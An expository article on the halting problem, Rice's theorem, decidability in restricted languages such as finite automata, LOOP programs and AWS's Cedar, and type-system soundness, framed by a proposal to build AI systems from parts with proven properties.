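# Restricting what programs can express so that their properties can be checked, and whether AI systems can be designed the same way

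## Why no checker works for every program, and what restricting the language changes

Program verification means establishing in advance how a program will behave, for instance that it will finish or that it will never overwrite another program's memory. Mathematicians proved between 1936 and 1953 that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every program. People still verify programs, often by restricting what a programming language can express so that the remaining programs are easier to check. Some compilers, for example, refuse to add a number to a name, and some languages make it impossible to write an endless loop. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes building AI systems in the same spirit, out of parts with proven properties. Whether this can work depends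 on what the limit rules out and what a restriction gains.

### Programs as data and the halting problem

A program is text, so one program can be the input to another. Alan Turing built on this idea in 1936, in *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. He described simple imaginary machines, each with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape to write on. He then designed a universal machine that reads the rules of any other machine from its tape and computes what that machine would compute. An interpreter does the same for programs in a modern programming language. A language is Turing-complete if it can express every computation that any computer could carry out (*CSC 341*, Grinnell College course notes, 2022). Python, C and Java are all Turing-complete, so they can also express computations that never end.

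The halting problem asks for an algorithm that takes any program and determines whether it will eventually stop or run forever. (A programmer can write the input into the program's text as a constant, so it is enough to consider programs that take none.) Turing showed that no machine can settle closely related questions, such as whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol. The shortest proof for halting itself comes from the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey, who had heard one from Turing in a railway carriage in 1953 and forgotten the details. Strachey (1965) worked out a three-line version and sent it to *The Computer Journal* as a letter. Suppose someone has written a function T that takes a program's text and always returns the right answer, true if the program stops and false if it does not. Then anyone can write this, given here in Python:

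```
def P():
    while T(P):
        pass
```

Suppose a checker T could correctly determine whether any program eventually stops, returning true if it does and false if it loops forever. We could then write a program P that applies T to P's own text, loops forever if T returns true, and stops if T returns false. Either answer would be wrong, so T cannot exist.

### Rice's theorem

No general algorithm can decide whether a program halts, and *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) showed that the same is true of nearly every other question about what a program computes. Rice wrote about sets of numbers that programs generate. The textbook chapter *Universality and uncomputability* (2019) gives the version that programmers usually meet, which needs two definitions.

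Two programs are equivalent if, on every input, they either return the same output or both run forever. A property of programs is semantic if, whenever two programs are equivalent, either both have it or neither does. For example, one program might double a non-negative whole number by multiplying it by two, and another by repeatedly adding two in a while loop. These programs are equivalent, and both have the semantic property "the output is never smaller than the input". "The text contains a while loop" is not semantic, because only one of them has it. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

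By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs in a Turing-complete language is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the correct yes-or-no answer for every program.

The proof turns any algorithm for the property into an algorithm for halting. Take the property "never returns the word FORBIDDEN", and suppose that an algorithm D decides it. To find out whether some program P halts, write a new program Q around it:

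```
def Q(x):
    run(P)                # discard whatever P outputs
    return "FORBIDDEN"
```

Q reaches its last line and returns the forbidden word on every input if P halts, and returns nothing if P runs forever. So Q has the property exactly when P doesn't halt, and D's answer about Q also determines whether P halts. D needs only Q's text, so nobody has to run Q. But no algorithm solves the halting problem, so D cannot exist.

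The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge used a program of this shape in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), its reply to a paper that applied Rice's theorem to AI. The program runs an unknown program P, then calls an unsafe function. This version needs a small fix, since P might call the unsafe function itself and then loop forever. Running P in a simulation that discards its effects prevents that call from doing anything.

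The same argument works for any non-trivial semantic property F, not just the one involving the forbidden word. Let LOOP be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that LOOP lacks F. (If LOOP has F, use the opposite property instead, since an algorithm that decides one also decides the other.) Because F is non-trivial, some program Y has it. Replace the last line of Q with `return Y(x)`. If P halts, Q is equivalent to Y and so has F. If P does not halt, Q is equivalent to LOOP and so lacks F. An algorithm that decides F would therefore solve the halting problem.

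### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single algorithm for all programs, but it doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs. A program that prints one line and stops, for example, is perfectly predictable. Rice made this point directly after his result: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." CSER compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

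Some particular programs do resist checking, though. The textbook chapter has a program of a few lines that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is false. *Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard*, an essay on the cost of verification, describes a Turing machine with 1,919 states, due to Stefan O'Rear, whose halting the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle. The machine searches for a contradiction in those axioms. If they are consistent it never stops, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem they cannot prove their own consistency. According to the essay, the machine is about the size of a Python program of 100 to 200 lines. CSER holds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. This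 is probably right about everyday code, but the Goldbach program is a reason not to rely on it too heavily. People can tell that the program is difficult only because they recognise the conjecture in it, and an equally difficult program that encoded no famous conjecture would look like any other.

The theorem also covers only semantic properties. Some non-semantic properties are easy to check, such as whether a program contains a variable called `k`, which a text search can settle. Others are undecidable, such as Grinnell College's example of whether a machine writes a 0 on its tape when it receives the input 001. Rice's theorem does not apply to this question, because two machines can accept the same inputs and differ on whether they write the 0.

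For practical purposes the limit holds even though real computers have finite memory and the theorem assumes an unlimited tape. A machine with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states, so in principle one could follow a run until it stops or repeats a state, after which it will repeat forever. But one kilobyte of memory already gives 2^8192 states, a number with 2,467 digits. Melo and colleagues add that the computer doing the checking would have to be much larger than the one being checked, and would itself need a larger one to check it. The essay on correct software shows that Strachey's trick also works in a finite form, in which no general method can determine whether a program halts within n steps in appreciably fewer than n steps.

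### Sound, complete and terminating checkers

A checker is an algorithm that accepts or rejects a program before it runs. It is sound for a property if it accepts only programs that have the property, complete if it accepts every program that has it, and terminating if it always stops with an answer. A checker that is all three would be a decision algorithm for the property. Rice's theorem shows that no such algorithm exists when the language is Turing-complete and the property is semantic and non-trivial.

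Any one of the three can go:

| Given up | Checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Termination | For "this program halts": run it, and accept when it stops | The checker runs forever on programs that do not halt |
| Completeness | For "this program halts": accept it if it has no loops and no function that calls itself | The checker rejects a loop that counts to ten |
| Soundness | For "never returns FORBIDDEN": try a thousand inputs for a minute each, and reject if the word appears | The checker accepts a program that fails on some other input |

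Giving up termination helps less than the table suggests. It works for halting because the checker can run the program and accept it if it stops. It doesn't work for a prohibition such as "never returns FORBIDDEN", because a program that has complied so far may still violate it later. Rice proved a stronger result that covers this case. If a non-trivial property holds of the program that never outputs anything, then no checker accepts exactly the programs that have the property, even if the checker may run forever on the rest. The proof uses the program Q above. If such a checker existed, we could run it on Q while running P alongside. Either P would stop or the checker would accept Q, and whichever happened first would tell us whether P halts. A checker for a prohibition therefore has to give up soundness or completeness.

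Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects every program is sound. A sound checker is more useful the more good programs it accepts, but no design is the best possible. Any sound, terminating checker wrongly rejects at least one good program. Adding that program as a special case produces a checker that is still sound and terminating and accepts one more good program.

### Three responses

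No checker can have every desirable property, so engineers choose which to give up. One option is to accept false alarms. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, runs automatically on ordinary programs and computes with approximations of their behaviour, for example by tracking only whether a number is positive or negative. When the approximation is too coarse, the tool raises an alarm about a correct program.

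Another option is to ask people for proofs. A computer can check mechanically whether a proof is valid, even if it could not have found the proof itself. Boyer and Moore (1982) proved the halting theorem this way in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*. They suggested definitions and intermediate lemmas, and the machine did the checking. Writing a proof can take a lot of work, and nobody can set a general limit on how much. If a computable formula bounded the length of the shortest termination proof by the length of the program, an algorithm could solve the halting problem by searching all proofs up to that length.

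The remaining choice is to restrict the programs. According to the textbook chapter, this is the main reason software verification is not doomed, because people can write a program from the start in a way that makes it easier to certify. Restricting programs is similar to accepting false alarms, since every sound, terminating checker defines a restricted class, the programs it accepts. The main difference is that programmers who know the rules beforehand write to follow them and are seldom surprised by a rejection. Type systems, which reject some correct programs, are an everyday example.

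### What it means for a restriction to make a property decidable

People say that a restriction "makes a property decidable" and mean at least three different things by it.

People who call a question decidable for a restricted class of programs may mean that one algorithm answers it for every program in the class, with yes for some and no for others. For example, if the programs have no loops or recursion and their only input is three yes-or-no values, a checker can find out whether a program ever returns FORBIDDEN by running it on all eight inputs. With L yes-or-no values, this method takes 2^L runs, so a decidable question can still be too slow to answer in practice.

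They may mean instead that every program in the class has the property. Consider the class of all programs that halt on every input. An algorithm that always answers yes correctly decides whether a member of this class halts. This is of little use, because "halts on every input" is itself a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can recognise which programs are in the class.

The restrictions that matter most to engineers define a class of programs in which membership is easy to check and guarantees the property. The standard example for halting is the class of programs without loops or recursion. A scan of the text shows whether a program belongs, and every program in the class halts because execution only moves forward through a finite text. Melo and colleagues give an even smaller example, a program whose last step clips its result to the range from 0 to 1. Such a program cannot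 return 2, whatever its earlier steps do. Their general method is to start with a finite set of parts proven to have a property and combine them only by operations that preserve it.

None of this contradicts Rice's theorem, because "contains no loop" is a property of a program's text, and the theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. The drawback is that the checker accepts the doubling program that multiplies but rejects the one that loops, even though both compute the same function.

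The essay on correct software argues that rejected programs cannot, in general, be translated automatically into the restricted language, and Rice's theorem makes the point precise. Being equivalent to some loop-free program is a non-trivial semantic property, so no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and either produce a loop-free equivalent or correctly report that none exists. Someone has to write a program that follows the rules, and for some tasks no such program exists.

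Keeping a language restricted also takes attention. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a web essay on systems that turned out to be able to run arbitrary programs, argues that this power will almost inevitably appear in any reasonably complex system unless someone actively prevents it. Adding one convenient feature to a configuration language can undo its guarantees.

Restricting a language can guarantee one property of its programs and still leave another undecidable. Rice noticed this on the last page of his paper, where he limited the programs to primitive recursive functions, roughly those a programmer can write using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin. Every such program halts. Yet for any program P, one can write a program in this class that takes a number t, simulates P for t steps, and returns 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if not. This program returns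 1 for some t exactly when P halts, so it is still undecidable whether a program in this class ever returns 1.

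## Which questions become decidable at each level of expressive power

Some languages are weak enough that an algorithm can decide whether any given program ever returns 1, but no algorithm can decide this for all primitive recursive functions. Languages can be usefully compared by whether an algorithm can decide three properties of their programs. The first is termination, which means that a program always halts. The second is emptiness, which means that a program rejects every input. Emptiness matters for safety because a programmer can write a test that accepts exactly the inputs on which a system does something forbidden, and if that test is empty, the system never does it. The third is equivalence, which means that two programs behave the same on every input. It matters when a programmer rewrites a program without intending to change its behavior.

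A single input can refute the claim that a program accepts no inputs, or that two programs are equivalent. If all the programs halt, testing inputs one by one will find such an input if it exists, and the difficulty is knowing when to stop. The question is decidable exactly when some algorithm can compute, from the programs' text, how far the search has to go.

### Finite automata and grammars

A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and reads its input once, letter by letter, updating its state after each letter. When the input ends, it accepts or rejects depending on its state. Two states are enough to check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Every run halts because the automaton takes one step per letter.

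An algorithm can decide emptiness by treating the automaton's states as points and its moves as arrows, then searching for a path from the start state to an accepting one. This takes time proportional to the number of points and arrows. The shortest such path never visits a state twice, so an automaton with n states that accepts at least one string accepts one with fewer than n letters.

We can check equivalence in much the same way, by running two deterministic automata side by side and looking for a reachable pair of states in which one accepts and the other rejects. Automata with n and m states have n × m pairs of states, so if they differ at all, they differ on a string of fewer than n × m letters. Nondeterministic automata may have several possible next states for the same letter, and they accept a string if any sequence of choices ends in acceptance. They can be exponentially smaller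 than deterministic automata that accept the same strings, but every known method of comparing two of them takes exponential time in the worst case.

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols. The rules "S becomes (S)S" and "S becomes nothing" generate all balanced strings of brackets. No finite automaton can recognise these strings, because it would have to count brackets nested to any depth. Programming language designers use context-free grammars to define syntax. An algorithm can always determine whether a given grammar generates a given string, in time proportional to the cube of the string's length.

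It also stays easy to decide emptiness, meaning whether a grammar generates nothing. An algorithm first marks every symbol that some rule turns into finished text. It then marks every symbol that some rule turns into only finished text and marked symbols, and repeats this step until no new marks appear. The grammar generates something if and only if its start symbol is marked.

Equivalence, however, becomes undecidable. The run of any machine M can be written as a string of successive snapshots, with every second one reversed so that a grammar can compare neighbours. From M's rules, one can construct a grammar that generates every string except a correct record of M running until it halts, because a wrong record needs only one error and the grammar can place it anywhere. This grammar generates every string exactly when M never halts. Deciding whether it is equivalent to a grammar that generates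 every string would therefore decide whether M halts.

### Programs with only bounded loops

Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, studied a small language for computing with non-negative whole numbers of any size. Its programs can copy one variable to another, add one to a variable, set a variable to zero, and repeat a block of instructions. This program doubles X:

```
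LOOP X
  X = X + 1
END
```

The value of X when a loop starts fixes the number of repetitions, even if X changes later, so LOOP programs always halt. They compute exactly the primitive recursive functions, which include addition, multiplication, powers, the nth prime and nearly every other function on whole numbers that people want to compute.

The depth of loop nesting also limits a program's running time. With one level of loops and k instructions, a program takes at most 2^k × x steps, where x is its largest input and is at least 1. With two levels, the limit comes from k successive applications of the function 2^x. With three, it comes from k successive applications of a function that turns x into a tower of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. Such limits can be useless in practice. Meyer and Ritchie remark that if a program needs the time allowed by seven levels, a run on any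 input larger than two would outlast the Milky Way. No algorithm can reliably find tighter limits either, because they proved that for programs with three or more levels, it is undecidable whether a program runs within the limits for one level fewer.

Program equivalence is decidable at one level but not at two. Hunt, Constable and Sahni (1980), in *On the Computational Complexity of Program Scheme Equivalence*, classify equivalence at one level as NP-complete, and *The Equivalence Problem of Simple Programs* (1970) reports that it is undecidable at two. NP-complete problems are decidable, and proposed solutions are quick to check, but every known method of finding them takes exponential time in the worst case. Strictly, it is the opposite question, whether two programs differ, that is NP-complete, since a single input on which they disagree proves that they do.

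Equivalence is decidable for programs without nested loops because their loops can only copy, clear and increment variables. Repeating the body of such a loop x times adds fixed amounts to the variables, and the pattern of copying soon repeats in a cycle. So the result is always a linear formula such as 3x + y + 2, perhaps with different cases depending on the remainder when x is divided by some fixed number. Whether two such programs are equivalent is then a question about linear formulas, which known methods can decide. A program with two levels of loops can also multiply, by adding 1 in a loop of length y inside a loop of length x. It can also simulate any machine, which is a greater obstacle to analysis.

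### The halting problem inside programs that always halt

For a machine M, let f(t) be 1 if M halts within t steps and 0 otherwise. Writing f as a LOOP program is easiest if M is a counter machine. This kind of machine has a few variables that hold whole numbers and a numbered list of instructions, which add one, subtract one, or jump to another instruction if a variable is zero. Counter machines can compute everything that Turing machines can, so their halting problem is undecidable too. The program for f has this outline:

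```
H = 0
LOOP T
  carry out one step of M
  if M has halted, set H = 1
END
```

For each of M's instructions, the program keeps a variable that is 1 if that instruction comes next and 0 if not. A loop over this variable runs once or not at all, so it works as an "if". Subtracting one and testing for zero each take another simple loop. The program can run these loops one after another instead of nesting them, so f needs only two levels of loops in total.

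As before, f returns 1 for some t exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that decided whether a two-level LOOP program always returns 0 would solve the halting problem. A program always returns 0 exactly when it is equivalent to the one-line program `H = 0`, so equivalence is undecidable as well.

The same construction applies to safety. If "set H = 1" is replaced with an instruction that does something forbidden, it is undecidable whether a program that always halts ever does the forbidden thing. Any single input can be checked by running the program on it until it halts. But M may take any number of steps to halt, and the number of values of t one has to try cannot be computed from the program's text.

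| Class | Does every program halt? | Emptiness | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic finite automata | Yes, after one step per letter | Linear time | Nearly linear time |
| Context-free grammars | Yes, checking a string takes cubic time | Linear time | Undecidable |
| LOOP programs, one level | Yes, in linear time | Decidable | Decidable, but finding a difference is NP-complete |
| LOOP programs, two or more levels | Yes, perhaps after an enormous time | Undecidable | Undecidable |
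| Turing-complete languages | No, and halting is undecidable | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The classes do not fall into a single order. Equivalence is undecidable for grammars, even though they cannot do everything that two-level LOOP programs can. It is decidable for one-level LOOP programs, even though these can add numbers.

Guaranteed termination makes some questions less undecidable. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, gives the example of whether a function has exactly one output value. If a program always halts, a search can refute this by finding two different outputs, but no search can confirm it. If the program might run forever, it may have no outputs at all, so Matos classifies the question as more undecidable, meaning that neither a search for confirmation nor a search for refutation always succeeds.

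### What remains decidable about programs that always halt

Rice's theorem fails for primitive recursive functions. For example, whether f returns 5 on input 0 is a non-trivial semantic property, but we can decide it by running the program, which always halts. Hoyrup's *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (2015) characterizes exactly which semantic properties of these functions are decidable. Hoyrup returned to the subject in a 2016 conference paper, *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions*.

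The theorem covers any class of always-halting functions whose programs an algorithm can list as f₀, f₁, f₂, …. The primitive recursive functions are one such class and the functions computable in polynomial time are another, so the theorem applies even when programs are guaranteed to halt quickly. A program's index is its number in the list, which serves as a measure of its size. A finite sequence of values also has an index, the smallest i for which fᵢ begins with those values. An algorithm can find this index by trying the programs in order, since they all halt.

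Every decidable property comes from combining two kinds of test. The first is whether f begins with a particular finite list of values, such as 5, 0, 2, which we can decide by running the program. The second uses a computable function h that never decreases and grows without limit. The test is whether, for every n, the first n values of f have an index of at most h(n). This means that each beginning of f must come from a small program, with a size limit that rises as the beginning gets longer.

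This second test needs only finitely many checks, although it appears to need infinitely many. Suppose the program under test has index i. Since fᵢ begins with the values in question, their index is at most i. The condition therefore holds automatically once h(n) reaches i, so only the earlier values of n need checking.

Hoyrup first characterises the semidecidable properties. A property is semidecidable if some checker accepts exactly the functions that have it, though the checker may run forever on the others. The functions with such a property form a union of sets. An algorithm can list these sets, and each one consists of the functions that pass one test of each kind. A property is decidable if and only if both it and its negation are semidecidable.

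One step of the proof shows that any general method that decides a property from a program's text could do so without the text, given only an upper limit on the program's index and the ability to run it on chosen inputs. The text thus adds nothing to testing except a limit on the program's size. This limit is not enough to decide "always returns 0", because no computable function of a program's size bounds how long it can keep returning 0 before it returns 1. If such a bound existed, one could decide whether M halts by trying f on inputs up to the bound.

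### Bounded inputs and the cost of enumeration

The argument about f works only if t can be arbitrarily large. If t must be below a million, one can check f by running it on every value, as one can with any program that always halts and has finitely many inputs.

Real systems have bounded inputs, but often too many to test one by one. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^1,000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens, or about 10^4,699. A computer that had tested 10^18 inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^36 of them.

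Nobody knows a shortcut that works for every program. Even for a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with n yes-or-no inputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes the circuit output yes. Faster methods depend on structure in the particular program. Consider this one, with a whole number x as its input:

```
if x > 100:
    y = 2*x
else:
    y = x + 100
```

To prove that y is never less than 2x, suppose that it is. The first branch sets y to 2x, so this would mean 2x < 2x, which is impossible. The second branch sets y to x + 100, so it would mean x + 100 < 2x. Then x would be greater than 100, but this branch runs only when x is at most 100. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, and the work grows with the number of branches instead of the number of inputs, because each branch computes a single linear formula.

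Linear arithmetic allows statements about whole numbers that use addition, comparison, multiplication by constants, "for all" and "there exists". Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that an algorithm can decide whether any such statement is true by removing the quantified variables one at a time. For example, "there is a whole number x strictly between a and b" becomes "a + 1 < b". Removing a variable sometimes introduces a condition on remainders, so "there is a whole number x with 2x = a" becomes "a is even". Once all the variables are gone, only statements about particular numbers remain, which can be checked by calculation.

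The full theory is decidable, but any algorithm for it needs doubly exponential time on some statements, roughly 2^(2^n) for a statement of length n. Without nested "for all" and "there exists", the problem is usually much easier. Finding whole numbers that satisfy a combination of linear conditions is NP-complete, and a plain list of linear inequalities can be solved in polynomial time if fractions are allowed.

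The theory of whole numbers becomes undecidable when variables can be multiplied together. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Alfred Tarski showed that the theory of real numbers with multiplication is decidable, but deciding it takes a great deal of computation. A language designer who wants decidability therefore has to consider both the operations and the data they act on. Many neural networks compute a linear formula in each region of their input space, but they can have so many regions that verification remains difficult.

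### Cedar, a language designed for analysis

Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed Cedar, an open-source language for rules about who may do what in an application. A rule that lets people view their own photos might look like this:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"view", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal };
```

The principal is the person or program making the request, and the resource is what the request would act on. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does.

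Cedar omits several features of general-purpose languages. Its rules cannot contain general loops or change data. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* gives speed as the reason for omitting loops, and says evaluation usually takes linear time and at worst quadratic time. *Cedar* (Torlak 2024), a talk by one of the language's designers, gives a cubic worst case instead. Under either bound, evaluation always finishes in polynomial time.

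*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes further restrictions. Rules can multiply a number only by a constant. They can match text only against simple patterns with wildcards, such as `*.jpg`, and can search only by testing membership in a set or group. Some of these limits matter more for speed than for decidability. For example, because Cedar's numbers have 64 bits, questions about rules that multiplied two variables would still be decidable, but could take much longer to answer.

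To analyse a set of rules, a compiler translates it into a logical formula for an SMT solver. This is a program that searches for values that make a formula true, with built-in methods for data such as numbers, text and sets. To check whether two sets of rules are equivalent, the compiler produces a formula that is true for any request that one set allows and the other denies. If the solver finds such a request, the programmer gets it as a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the two sets are equivalent for all requests. The proof covers infinitely many requests without listing them, since names and groups can vary without limit.

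Groups created the main obstacle to decidability. In Cedar, groups can belong to other groups, but no group may belong to itself, even indirectly. Without this condition, the solver might report an impossible counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and B to A. Stating the condition for all groups requires the quantifier "for all", which made the formulas undecidable and led to timeouts. Cutler and colleagues solved this by stating the condition only for the finite number of people, groups and resources that a rule mentions, either directly or through expressions such as `resource.owner`. Torlak (2026) proves in *SymCert* that this loses nothing, because an impossible arrangement elsewhere can always be repaired without changing what the rules decide. The text of a Cedar rule therefore limits how much of the world an analysis must consider, unlike the text of the LOOP program for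 f.

With this method the solver can determine whether a set of rules denies every request, allows every request, allows everything that another set allows, or overlaps with another set. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a photo application has one long rule that lets owners see all their photos and lets other people see image files that are not private. A programmer splits it into two `permit` rules and a `forbid` rule for private files. The analysis finds that the new version is stricter, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. After the programmer attaches the exception for private files only to the rule for other people, the solver proves that the corrected version is equivalent to the original rule.

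Programs are harder to analyse when they are written in more expressive languages. Rego, a popular authorization language, is based on Datalog, which allows recursive rules. Plain Datalog programs always terminate, but whether two of them are equivalent is undecidable, so Cutler and colleagues think an analysis tool for Rego would be difficult to build. Cedar's restrictions also limit what it can express. When Cutler and colleagues rewrote two example applications from another authorization language, one modelled on Google Drive and one on GitHub, they had to simplify the GitHub example so that each code repository had a single organisation as its owner.

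The measured times are short. Cutler and colleagues checked a rewrite of every rule in three example applications, running each check 50 times. Translating and solving together took a median of about 45 milliseconds for the Google Drive example, 61 for GitHub and 120 for a to-do list application. When they introduced an error into the rewrite, the times rose to between 55 and 134 milliseconds. Torlak later ran a wider set of checks on eight example applications. In every application, the median question took under 20 milliseconds to translate and under 40 to solve. The largest application, with 15 rules and 448 questions, took seven seconds in total. The checks found possible mistakes in three of the eight applications.

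These eight examples come from Cedar's developers and have at most 15 rules each, so the times may not carry over to much larger sets. Decidability guarantees that a correct solver will eventually answer, but not that it will do so within milliseconds. Torlak has proved the translation into formulas correct for the whole language, but she assumes that the solver is correct.

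## How type systems rule out errors by rejecting some correct programs

Cedar can do without loops because its rules only have to allow or deny a request. General-purpose languages need loops, so most questions about their programs are undecidable. Many still have a type checker, which looks only for operations applied to the wrong kind of data, such as adding a number to a truth value. The checker assigns each expression a type, such as number or text, and rejects the program if the types don't fit together.

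### Typing rules for a tiny language

Consider a language with only whole numbers, the truth values `true` and `false`, sums, comparisons and conditionals. It needs five typing rules.

| Expression | Type | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| a whole number, such as `3` | Number | none |
| `true` or `false` | Boolean | none |
| `a + b` | Number | `a` and `b` are both Numbers |
| `a < b` | Boolean | `a` and `b` are both Numbers |
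| `if c then a else b` | T | `c` is a Boolean, and `a` and `b` both have type T |

The checker accepts an expression if these rules give it a type. The steps that lead to the type form a derivation, here written with each conclusion below the line and its conditions above:

```
1 : Number   2 : Number     3 : Number   4 : Number
-----------------------     -----------------------
    1 < 2 : Boolean             3 + 4 : Number        0 : Number
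----------------------------------------------------------------
            if 1 < 2 then 3 + 4 else 0 : Number
```

To find a derivation, the checker starts with the whole expression and works inwards. Only one rule fits each form of expression, so it never has to try alternatives, and it visits each part of the program once.

The program `1 + (if 1 < 2 then 3 else false)` would run without error, because 1 is less than 2, so the conditional becomes 3 and the result is 4. But the checker rejects the program because the two branches of the conditional have different types, and no rule gives such a conditional a type. A designer could add a rule that skips the unused branch when the condition compares two constants. The checker would then accept this program but still reject similar ones with more complicated conditions.

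Larger languages also have variables and functions. The function `x => x + 1` has the type Number → Number because its body has the type Number if x does.

### Progress and preservation

A type system is sound if no program it accepts can cause the errors it is meant to exclude. Robin Milner proved soundness for a realistic language in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978). He gave every expression a mathematical meaning, with a special value "wrong" for errors, and showed that an expression with a type never has that value. *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness* (1994), by Andrew Wright and Matthias Felleisen, uses single steps of execution instead, and most later proofs follow this approach.

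In the tiny language, `3 + 4` becomes `7` in one step, and `if true then a else b` becomes `a`. Numbers and truth values are finished results, called values. An expression is stuck if it is not a value and no step applies to it, as with `1 + false`. Soundness then follows from two lemmas:

- Progress: an expression with a type is either a value or can take a step.
- Preservation: if an expression of type T takes a step, the result also has type T.

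The typing rule for a sum `a + b` requires both parts to have type Number. To prove progress for the sum, we may assume that the lemma holds for these smaller expressions. If either part can take a step, so can the sum. Otherwise both parts are values, and the computer can add them because the only values of type Number are whole numbers.

The conditional is the interesting case of preservation. `if true then a else b` evaluates to `a`, so if the whole expression has type T, `a` must have type T too. `b` must also have type T, in case the condition is false. The rule therefore requires both branches to have the same type, which is why it rejects the harmless program above.

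An accepted program that hasn't finished can therefore always take a step, and it still has a type afterwards, so it never gets stuck. This guarantee covers only the errors that the designer has modelled as stuck expressions. If we add division with a rule that `a / b` is a Number when both parts are, then `1 / 0` has a type but can't take a step, and progress fails. Designers usually repair the proof by adding a step that turns `1 / 0` into an exception, which is a defined way to stop. The theorem holds again, but programs can still crash when they divide by zero. They can also run forever, unless the language has types that enforce termination.

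### Why a sound checker must reject some good programs

If an error counts as an output, Rice's theorem implies that every sound, terminating checker for a Turing-complete language rejects some error-free programs. To prove this directly for type errors, we can adapt the previous section's program that simulates a counter machine M, which handles only whole numbers:

```
def Q(t):
    simulate M for t steps
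    if M has halted:
        return t + false
    return t
```

The simulation cannot cause a type error, so Q causes one for some t if M halts, and otherwise always returns its input. A sound checker must reject Q whenever M halts. If it also accepted every error-free program, it would accept Q exactly when M never halts, and we could use it to solve the halting problem. So for some M that never halts, the checker rejects Q.

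Q needs only bounded loops, so designers can't avoid the problem by banning endless ones.

Programmers usually deal with a rejection by rewriting the program. For example, if a conditional has to return either a number or a truth value, they can define a type with two labelled alternatives. Any code that uses the result must then handle both cases, which means a little more work for the programmer and an extra test when the program runs.

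### When type checking itself becomes undecidable

Designers can also make types more expressive, so that the checker accepts more programs. The function `x => x` returns its argument unchanged and works on any data, so Milner's system gives it the type "A → A, for every type A". Type systems of this kind are called Hindley-Milner systems, after Milner and J. Roger Hindley, who had found similar types earlier. They can infer types, so programmers don't need to write them down.

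Type inference works by solving equations. For `x => x + 1`, the algorithm gives x an unknown type A. Adding 1 requires A = Number, so the function has the type Number → Number. For `x => x(x)`, which applies its argument to itself, x must be a function that accepts arguments of its own type, so A = A → B, where B is the type of the result. No finite type solves this equation, because the right-hand side is always longer than the left. The algorithm therefore rejects the function, even though `(x => x(x))(y => y)` runs without error and returns `y => y`.

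An algorithm can always solve such equations or find that they have no solution, so Hindley-Milner inference is decidable. Harry Mairson proved in 1990 that it takes exponential time in the worst case. These definitions show how quickly types can grow:

```
d0 = x => (x, x)
d1 = x => d0(d0(x))
d2 = x => d1(d1(x))
```

The results contain two, four and sixteen copies of x. Three more lines of the same kind give a function whose type, written out in full, contains more than four billion copies of A. Ordinary programs rarely do anything like this, and type inference on them is fast.

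Jean-Yves Girard and John Reynolds independently invented a more expressive system, System F, which allows "for every type A" anywhere in a type, including the type of an argument. System F accepts `x => x(x)`, because x can have the type "A → A, for every type A" and so can take itself as an argument. But Wells (1994) proved in *Typability and type checking in the second-order λ-calculus are equivalent and undecidable* that types cannot be inferred in general. No algorithm can tell, for every program without written types, whether it has any type in System F or whether it has a particular type.

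Wells started from a problem called semi-unification. Hindley-Milner inference uses ordinary unification, which looks for values of the unknowns that make two types identical. Semi-unification looks for values that make one type a special case of another, as Number → Number is a special case of A → A. Other researchers had already shown that semi-unification is undecidable, and Wells translated it into questions about whether a program has a particular type. Dudenhefner (2021) calls this translation "astonishingly simple" in *The Undecidability of System F Typability and Type Checking for Reductionists*. Wells needed a much more complicated proof to show that it is also undecidable whether a program has any type at all.

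The difficulty disappears if programmers write enough types themselves. When they give the type of every argument in a System F program and mark each place where they use a general type as a specific one, the checker can again apply one rule to each expression. Haskell compilers similarly require annotations for such types where inference would otherwise fail.

Java programmers write most types themselves, but Grigore (2016) proved in *Java Generics are Turing Complete* that type checking in Java is still undecidable. The cause is subtyping. Integer is a subtype of Number, so a program can use an integer wherever it needs a number. The type `List<? super Integer>` covers lists that a program may add integers to. `List<Number>` is a subtype of it because Integer is a subtype of Number, so the order of comparison reverses inside the brackets.

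Types can nest to any depth. Each comparison removes an outer layer and swaps the two sides, and a class declaration can insert new layers. Grigore uses the nested class names as the tape of a Turing machine, and the swapping moves a reading head back and forth along it. For any machine and input, this construction gives two types, the first of which is a subtype of the second if and only if the machine halts. One of Grigore's examples is a machine that checks whether the standard axioms of set theory are consistent. If they are, it is impossible to prove from those axioms whether a Java compiler should accept the resulting program.

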